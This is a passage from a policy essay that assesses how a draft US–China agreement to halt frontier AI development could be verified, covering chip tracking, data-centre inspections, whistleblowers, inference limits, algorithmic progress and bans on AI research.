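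That bound is too high to be reassuring, and public data cannot lower it much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the uncertainty in most of its estimates at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, half a percent of the 20 million, would be far too small to show up as a discrepancy. Treaty inspectors would have the manufacturers' sales records and serial numbers, which are much more precise, but could use them to track only the chips whose later owners also kept records.

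Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its public map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch is a small organisation using permits, news reports and commercial satellite images, and governments could do better. But the map is mostly of the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites mapped when it was made were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

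### Smuggling and China's own chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. The higher figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the total held by all Chinese owners at the end of that year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, and expresses only a hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate of China's compute.

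Smuggled chips could be in data centres that operate openly. A Chinese company that obtained them in breach of American law could declare them once China had joined the agreement, and compensation would give it a reason to do so. It would be hard to check that the company had declared them all, because the manufacturer's records would show only the first buyer, perhaps in a third country, and American inspectors would have no reliable total to compare with China's register.

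China also makes its own AI chips, mainly through Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of NVIDIA's. The main constraint is memory. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

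These figures matter more for commercial competition than for a ban, because even a small fraction of NVIDIA's output is a very large number of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia already has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Inspectors could not control this supply through TSMC or ASML. They would need access to Chinese factories, and the longer they took to get it, the more chips would already have been made.

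A hidden cluster of Huawei chips would need far more electricity and cooling than a cluster of American chips with the same capacity, which helps inspectors. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times the rate at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size partly from satellite images, so the method can work in China, at least for a site that nobody is trying to hide.

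### Which clusters inspectors could find

Inspectors could be confident of finding clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster needs as much power as a city, billions of dollars of equipment and a large workforce. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult for a state to hide one, but they do not completely rule it out.

Whether foreign governments could find a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips depends on whether anyone is hiding it. The evidence from cooling and electricity supports Scher and colleagues' view that 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find at an ordinary commercial site. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state that takes trouble over concealment could hide clusters of this size. Below 10,000 chips, foreign governments would depend mainly on the honesty and competence of the local authorities, who have sales records and can enter buildings. Below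 100, even the local authorities would depend on informants and on owners coming forward.

The danger of a missed cluster depends on what it could train. At the speed assumed in the draft agreement, 1,000 H100s would exceed the training limit in 12 days but would need 16 years to match the largest runs of 2025. To match those runs, 10,000 H100s would need 19 months and 100,000 would need about two months. With 2025 methods, the most worrying clusters have between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which is large enough to train a leading model and small enough for a determined state to have some chance of hiding. Better algorithms would make smaller clusters worrying too.

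For clusters in this range, whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip may be more useful than satellites. Baker and colleagues point out that both could work even if a state divided a project among small sites. A secret project needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues expect many to be willing, since states would sign the agreement only at a time of widespread concern about AI. Their willingness is less certain where informants face severe punishment, which is one reason the agreement also lets states demand inspections of suspect sites.

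A state can hide chips most easily before the first inventory, while sales are legal and nobody has to report where the chips go. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government facilities probably did not exist yet but might appear as governments came to see AI as strategically important. Governments can reduce this risk before any treaty by recording chip sales and the location of large clusters. Barnett and colleagues judge that the technology for tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors is ready, and they urge governments to begin soon.

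## Checking what the chips are used for

A data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer users' questions, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Article VII of the draft agreement requires states to accept continuous on-site checks at every covered chip cluster, including military ones. The article lists possible methods, and the technical body chooses among them for each site.

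### Inspectors, sensors and reruns

Resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can establish who touches the machines and whether anyone removes chips or changes the cabling. Such inspection has precedents in ordinary industry. Scher and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are on site. But neither inspectors nor cameras can tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a model or running one.

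Sensors outside the chips can measure power, heat and network traffic. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy in a regular rhythm, while inference, such as running a chatbot, rises and falls with demand during the day. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think these measurements may distinguish training from inference but are too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of training or inference.

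Operators would therefore also declare what their chips had computed, and the technical body would have some of the work rerun. For a training run, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and the code and data used in between. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, repeat the computation on chips they trust, and check that it turns one saved copy into the next. The results often match only approximately, because chips can add up rounded numbers in a different order each time. A dishonest operator could create false records that pass a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues say that detecting these requires further tests.

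Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share *f* of the declared intervals is false and inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 1 percent of the intervals false and 300 reruns, the chance is about 95 percent.

Reruns can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that it is complete. To look for undeclared work, inspectors would add up the declared computation and compare it with how much the chips could have done given their power use. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 percent could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which could exceed the training limit in 12 days.

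Baker and colleagues designed their system to catch misuse involving thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed in the draft agreement, 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, or 15 times the training limit. A system that met their standard could therefore miss a clear violation of the agreement, though it should catch a training run as large as the biggest one in 2025.

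### Slow connections and shutdown

The technical body can also restrict how chips operate, most usefully by slowing the connections between them. In training, groups of chips that work on different examples normally have to combine their changes to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, that means exchanging about 140 gigabytes, which takes 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. An answer to a user is only a few kilobytes of text. Slow connections would therefore make training across many groups very inefficient, while each group large enough to hold the model could still answer questions.

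Scher and colleagues make this claim only for the algorithms of 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that developers will learn to train large models across separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If they do, slow connections will no longer be a reliable barrier.

If no available method gives enough assurance, Article VII requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors then check continuously that they stay off. This needs no new technology, because chips that draw no power cannot compute. But it also ends every permitted use of those chips, so how much AI people could keep under the agreement depends on how good the other methods are.

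### What works today

Barnett and colleagues gave their highest rating for technological readiness to continuous monitoring of data centres and to restrictions applied there. They gave a low rating to monitoring through the chips themselves or through software, and a rating in between to chips designed to run models but not to train them efficiently.

Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Barnett and colleagues asked whether each measure faces technological hurdles, while Harack and colleagues asked whether rival states could confirm compliance under pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid algorithmic progress and secret military use of the chips. The Harack report is not fully independent of MIRI, since Aaron Scher co-wrote both papers.

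Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices outside them, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. It will probably be possible to circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

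| Method | State of development | Main thing still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready | Enough trained staff |
| Sensors and network devices outside the chips | Pilots; possibly months to deploy with focused effort | Precision, and proof against determined cheating |
| Rerunning declared work | Pilots | Reliable detection of false records |
| Slow connections | Usable with 2025 algorithms | Protection against training methods that need less communication |
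| Secure monitoring inside the chips | Two to five years, by MIRI's 2025 estimate | Chips that rival states can both trust |
| Switching chips off | Ready | Nothing technical |

### Monitoring inside the chips

Built-in monitoring would let inspectors check chips remotely, so states might no longer have to gather them at a limited number of sites. It would build on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could record what the chip does and sign the record with a secret key that the owner cannot read or change.

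Scher and colleagues took their estimate of two to five years from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They kept the figure in 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since. The estimate assumes a capable state that might try to break the mechanism but would face major consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Once a secure design existed, manufacturers would still have to produce new chips or adapt old ones. Scher and colleagues hope that adapting chips whose locations are already known would take one to two years.

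Some leading chips already have confidential computing, which lets several parties run a program on their combined data without seeing each other's. Harack and colleagues think this could let checks start quickly. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing versions are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

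The 2026 work described by MIRI and its collaborators mostly avoids this problem by putting the monitoring outside the chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, still calls it an unsolved challenge to prove that nobody has sabotaged an advanced chip during manufacture. His design works as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between the operator's machines.
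2. The taps turn each record into a short code, or hash, which would change if anyone altered the record. The foreign inspectors receive only these codes, and the operator keeps the records.
3. The inspectors later choose some records at random. The operator brings them into a secure room at the site with no outside connection.
4. Computers in the room check the records against the codes and rerun the work to see whether it explains the traffic. Only a result in an agreed format leaves the room.

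Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each supplies its own simple computers for the critical steps and the results must match. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install. He also warns that the system would screen millions of computations a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce several false alarms daily. The countries would need an agreed way to tell a fault from cheating.

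Engineers have begun to build and test parts of this approach. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A start-up called Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both its successes and its failures. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers mostly agree on what a first working version should include. But *If you can't trust, then verify*, a LessWrong post about the design, notes at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

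A pilot on one rack does not establish that the United States and China would trust such a system across millions of chips. No comparable pilot supports the estimate of two to five years for monitoring inside the chips. A government that signed the agreement in December 2026 would have to rely on inspectors, basic sensors, slow connections and shutdown.

### Protecting military and commercial secrets

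AI companies' weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars, and armed forces use AI chips for classified work. An inspector with enough access to confirm compliance may also be able to steal trade or military secrets. Theft would also damage the agreement, because an inspector who learned a more efficient training method could pass it to a secret project at home. Harack and colleagues regard this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

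They propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. As in Cankaya's design, an operator's machines would produce codes that commit the operator to particular data without revealing it. The operator would later send the data to the neutral site, where a program would confirm that it matched the codes, test it against the rules, and report only whether it passed. In a small trial of related technology, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Cankaya's design goes further by never letting confidential data leave the operator's facility, even in encrypted form.

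The monitoring equipment could itself be used for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both sides examine, inspecting random samples of the finished devices, and physically limiting what the devices can transmit.

For military sites, Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that other states may think this unfair. More seriously, a government planning to cheat would choose one of these sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that an inspector can examine the chips without coming near a weapons programme. This would help with future data centres but not with classified systems that already combine the two.

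The draft agreement also weakens its own protection of secrets, because Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, without filtering. A French or Indian company might accept inspection by an international body but not want the US and Chinese governments to have its data. The body would have little to pass on if it received only the results of automated tests, so secrecy depends on testing equipment that is still in development. Until that equipment is ready, states would have to accept some leaks, rely on weaker checks or switch off the most sensitive clusters.

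### Intelligence and whistleblowers

On-site checks cover only declared clusters. Article X covers everything else, mainly through member states' intelligence services. Each state promises not to interfere with other members' satellites and similar monitoring, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using both their own information and the technical body's.

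Article X also protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. States may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and confidentiality contracts do not apply to such reports. The technical body must provide secure channels for reporting, and member states must offer asylum. Scher and colleagues leave open whether to pay informants, because governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

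How well whistleblowing would work depends on how many people know about a secret project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of them independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. A government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, which would make both figures too optimistic. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people that AI development needs, though data centres would still need builders, maintenance staff and managers. Whistleblowing would therefore become less reliable as AI took over more of the research.

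### Could the United States or China block an inspection?

A state that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared place. Once the Executive Council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

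An owner could erase software within twenty-four hours but probably couldn't remove a large cluster unnoticed in that time. Ten thousand H100s, for example, fill 1,250 standard servers. The hardware itself would prove a violation, because the owner should have declared it.

However, the United States and China must both approve an inspection, and nothing in the text stops a Council member from voting on an inspection of its own territory. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself or an ally. Even after approval, the host country has a say in choosing the inspectors, so it could delay a visit by objecting to them unless it had already accepted enough inspectors in advance.

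The other procedures do not remove this veto. An accused country must acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, but a formal finding that it broke the agreement also requires consensus. If a country blocked an inspection, other states would probably take that as a sign of guilt, and could impose sanctions or, on credible evidence, take protective action without the Council's prior approval. Individual states would then be acting without a neutral finding, which is dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous and an inspection would be most useful.

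Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead by default unless three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. The Council in the draft has only two members, so excluding the accused would let its rival order inspections alone, though the annual limit would restrain abuse. The United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms. But the current draft doesn't guarantee either country inspections of the other's suspected secret clusters, only of its declared ones.

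### When running a model is dangerous

The draft agreement focuses on training. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. They considered this focus acceptable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence substantially by inference alone. They warned that if capabilities kept growing before an agreement took effect, checking inference would become harder and more expensive, and perhaps impossible.

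The draft agreement assumes that existing models cannot contribute substantially to AI research. The automated alignment research of 2026 makes that assumption hard to defend, because Claude agents devised and tested ways of training other models, including one more capable than themselves. Research on capabilities involves much the same work: choosing data, changing the training, measuring the result and trying again. The agents relied mostly on published techniques, so these experiments do not show that AI can replace a company's best researchers, but AI could contribute substantially without replacing them.

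A large data centre with 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 such agents, each writing 50 tokens per second. This assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and so needs about 200 billion operations per token. At 5 percent of their peak speed, the chips would produce about 5 million tokens per second. Slow connections would not stop the agents, because each could work on a small group of chips. Power measurements would show inference, which is permitted.

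Inspectors would have to find out which model was running and what it was doing. Identifying the model is a technical problem that reruns may eventually solve. In the discussion under Cankaya's paper, one commenter suggests developing checks on inference before checks on training, and auditing finished models in the meantime. Judging the purpose is much harder, and Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the most difficult violation to detect. A request to make a program use less memory could help a weather forecaster or an AI developer, and a research team could split its project into many harmless-looking requests. AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how complete that screening is.

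No inspector would visit someone who owned only 16 H100s, yet by the same calculation those chips could run about 160 agents if the model fitted in their memory. People can already download the weights of many capable models. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use largely outside their proposals, though they think network taps or monitoring inside the chips might eventually cover it.

The best defence of the draft agreement is that ideas need testing. Sixteen H100s take a week to run an experiment of 10²² FLOP, and anything larger requires approval, so thousands of automated researchers could still spend most of their time waiting for results. This would slow them considerably, but they could still find improvements in small experiments, and each improvement that worked at larger scale would make the limits on training less protective.

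A government could restrict data centres to an approved list of models chosen because they are poor at AI research. Inspectors would then need to identify only the model, not the purpose of every request. Users would lose some of the most capable coding agents, because the skills that make an agent good at programming also make it useful for AI research. If inspectors could not enforce even this rule, Article VII would require the operators to switch the chips off.

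Either response would reduce the access to current AI that the draft agreement promised to preserve. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their plan depends on stopping AI development soon, and that plans that don't assume an early stop would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail. By late 2026, a government could no longer adopt the 2025 rules on inference unchanged. Before signing, it would have to test how much the leading models can contribute to AI research and decide which of them people may keep running.

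## Restricting research on better algorithms and chips

A limit on FLOP holds AI back only while training methods stay roughly the same, because better algorithms would let developers make progress within the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to ban some research too, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic sees a similar problem with a much milder plan, in which companies would agree to limit pre-training. Anthropic warns that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

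### How quickly progress would undo the limits

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold each year. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep together without monitoring, need two years to reach the main training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the computation needed falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *n* years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in

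time = 2 years ÷ *r*ⁿ

With *r* = 3 and *n* = 3, the divisor is 27 and the time is about 27 days. To restore the two-year delay, the authorities would have to cut the chip limit to 0.6 H100-equivalents and monitor individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

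Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, which is close to two years of average progress. Another discovery of that size would shorten a training run that takes two years on 16 H100s to about 100 days. If it came after three years of ordinary progress, which would already have shortened the run to 27 days, the run would take less than four days. Governments could respond to a steady trend by tightening the limits, but they might have little warning of a jump. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than deep learning, which trains large neural networks, might need far less computation.

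The threefold estimate covers only pre-training between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least computation. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper forecast a fall of around 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

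| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time on 16 H100s after one year | Time after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of both intervals) | 1 year | 3 months |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 27 days |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 73 days | 18 hours |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 37 days | 2 hours |

The last two rows are extrapolations from weak data. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because developers seldom disclose how much computation they used and each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models. Several estimates are close to the older figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to eightfold from Meta's Llama models.

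Better data may also account for much of the high estimates. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. Distillation mainly helps developers catch up with a stronger model, so it would help less under a ban that prevented anyone from building stronger models to distill.

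A cap on computation might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested saved little computation, less than tenfold in total. Most of the measured progress came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and better balancing model size and data. If future discoveries are like these, developers confined to small runs would gain less from them. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for large models are extrapolations over five orders of magnitude. The findings weaken the case for the high rows of the table more than the case for restricting research, since even a twofold yearly saving would reduce two years to three months within three years.

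### The pretraining data of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. It measures this by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one half.

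*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The paper found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

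Loss falls when a developer uses more computation, better data or better algorithms. The figures do not separate these causes, so they do not show that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, or that the threefold yearly saving has become 21-fold. Also, over a small range, each equal step down in loss requires multiplying the computation by about the same factor. If a fall of 0.022 is equivalent to multiplying computation by *k*, a fall of 0.156 is equivalent to multiplying it by *k* to the power 7.1, which is about 18 if *k* is 1.5 and about 2,400 if *k* is 3. To find the saving, one would need to know how much computation each model used and subtract the effect of the larger runs.

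The steep fall may not last either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 combined two years of research. On this account, the company then caught up through a series of larger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He also reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and adds that OpenAI admitted the test sample was small.

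Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica reports scores of 127 and 149 for them on a scale of general capability, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, makes the same point. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compared open reasoning models that had equal loss but different release dates. Capability rose over time among these models, about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall.

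A government therefore can't use the 2026 data to set a new rate for the table, but the data suggest that a ban on pre-training research alone would leave much of AI progress unaffected. Scher and colleagues address this by including post-training and inference algorithms in their ban.

### What Articles VIII and IX would restrict

Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts four kinds of research:

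- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- methods of training at scattered, unmonitored sites, or of evading the limits on FLOP
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions on chip research are meant to keep inspections effective. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide. A new way of making chips could let a state bypass the few factories that inspectors watch. The technical body could later extend the restrictions to other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired systems, or to consumer hardware if it became good at training.

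Each member state sends a representative to the technical body's Research Controls division, which classifies restricted research as controlled or banned. States must monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They must prevent banned research and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Article VIII does not assign any of the four kinds of restricted research to either class, so a government would have to sign before it knew how much research it had to stop.

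Research on particular applications stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. The examples in Article VIII are medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

The training limits help enforce these research rules. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research. A company that made a discovery in secret could not use it openly at that scale. Nobody would check which methods people use in runs below 10²² FLOP.

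Under Article IX, each state has a domestic agency explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The agency also provides a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. For international checks, the article suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people who work in neighbouring fields or used to do restricted research, possibly with the interviewee's home government watching. The technical body could also monitor where these people work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

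Scher and colleagues think penalties may have to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that states could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also mention the gentler option of paying researchers to work on something harmless, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

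### How many people the rules would cover

Scher and colleagues give a range of estimates, depending on whom one counts:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the leading models | Hundreds |
| Researchers at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

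The estimate of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 contributors that six developers named in their papers and announcements. The rest allows for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day. Interviewing 70,000 would take 280, which is feasible but would need a large staff with enough expertise to notice an evasive answer.

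For everyone else, the ban would depend on people obeying the law. In *Why a research ban?*, another page of the online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. They would leave the remaining 0.1 percent to the police and intelligence agencies. That share would be five of the 5,000 company researchers, but 10,000 of the ten million people with basic knowledge. Most of the 10,000 could not invent a better algorithm, and they would have to work without funding or respectable colleagues. It is reasonable to predict that research would slow a great deal, but the guess gives little assurance that nobody would make a discovery like the transformer.

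### Free speech

Publishing or teaching an algorithm is a form of speech, so the ban would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default. This "born secret" doctrine applies even to information that a private person works out independently. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

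Scher and colleagues call the constitutional question unresolved and do not argue that courts would uphold their ban. They point to other legal restrictions on technical information. Export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid inventors from disclosing or even using an invention. The United States also used its arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996.

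These laws make a partial ban plausible, but they are weaker support for Article VIII, which would forbid teaching and publishing across part of a large civilian science. Joining a treaty would not help, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights in the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding. Withdrawing public funding would be legally safer than restricting publication, but companies pay for most of the leading research themselves.

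The Progressive case also shows that a court cannot make public information secret again. Researchers have already published the transformer and many later improvements, so a research ban could hold back only new discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private.

### Unclear boundaries and useful research

Article VIII restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities, but researchers may not know whether a method does so until someone tries it. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a specific application. Had Article VIII been in force, the team might have concluded in good faith that it didn't restrict their work.

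Scher and colleagues reply that the Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and revise the boundaries as the science changed, much as an American agency now decides which nuclear information is secret. Urgent changes could take effect at once, as with the training limits. However, the division would not help a researcher who saw no reason to ask, and severe penalties would make cautious people avoid permitted work close to the boundary.

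Scher and colleagues hope that the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, though they admit it may have to be fairly broad within AI. The exemption for applications protects a team that trains a model to read X-rays, but it offers less protection to scientists who rely on general-purpose models, because the agreement prevents improvements to those models.

Restricting research on better algorithms would also restrict some alignment research, which the ban is supposed to give time to succeed. In 2026, Anthropic's agents looked for a better way for a weak model to teach a stronger one. Such a method would help people supervise more capable AI, but it would also be a better way to train a capable model. Research on how models work internally could also reveal how to build more efficient ones.

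Article VIII does not mention alignment, so alignment work is subject to control or prohibition only if it falls within the four restricted kinds. The exceptions in Article IV would not exempt such work, because permission for a larger training run does not make a banned method legal. The online resources suggest paying former AI researchers to do alignment research with negligible overall risk, which supports an exemption but leaves open who would judge the risk. A workable agreement would probably need a separate procedure for alignment that lets researchers test a promising method at a secure site and share the results only with approved colleagues.

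### Small teams

Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, particularly if they were developing an alternative to deep learning. They expect intelligence agencies to detect large efforts and whistleblowers to expose some of the small ones. More generally, they argue that legal restrictions would greatly slow anyone who had to work in secret. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect underground networks for sharing results, and want governments to pursue them as seriously as they would pursue people trying to enrich uranium in a garage.

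Some discoveries depend on scale, which gives a ban some protection against small teams. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that an innovation may bring little or no benefit in a small training run but a large benefit in a big one. A team with a few chips might therefore test a good idea, see no improvement, and discard it.

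The transformer's advantage would not have been hard to spot, however. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At the speed assumed in the draft agreement, one H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP in about a second. A small team could therefore have found the advantage and seen it grow while staying far below any monitored limit. The team would still need a larger training run to turn such a discovery into a dangerous model. Secret research is therefore most dangerous when the team also has hidden chips, or when the discovery improves efficiency so much that 16 chips are enough to train such a model.

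### Research by AI systems

Interviews and employment records are ways of monitoring people. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that algorithmic progress depended on human skill and effort, so they thought a ban could work by deterring a few thousand people. But by late 2026, AI was doing part of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

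Large-scale reinforcement learning is another plausible explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. It is therefore uncertain how much research AI can do without people. According to Lorica, Pachocki nevertheless expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

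The prohibition in Article VIII applies to "any entity" in a state, so a company could not avoid it by assigning the work to AI agents. Such work would be hard to detect, however. A secret project that would otherwise need 200 researchers might manage with ten people and many agents, leaving few gaps in employment records. Auditors inside an organisation could read its agents' logs, but only if they already suspected that organisation.

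Scher and colleagues proposed halting development before AI could substantially automate AI research. If METR is right about Anthropic, that point may already have passed. A government that adopted the research ban now would also have to keep records of what the most capable coding agents do, and Article IX does not provide for such records.

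## What nuclear nonproliferation shows

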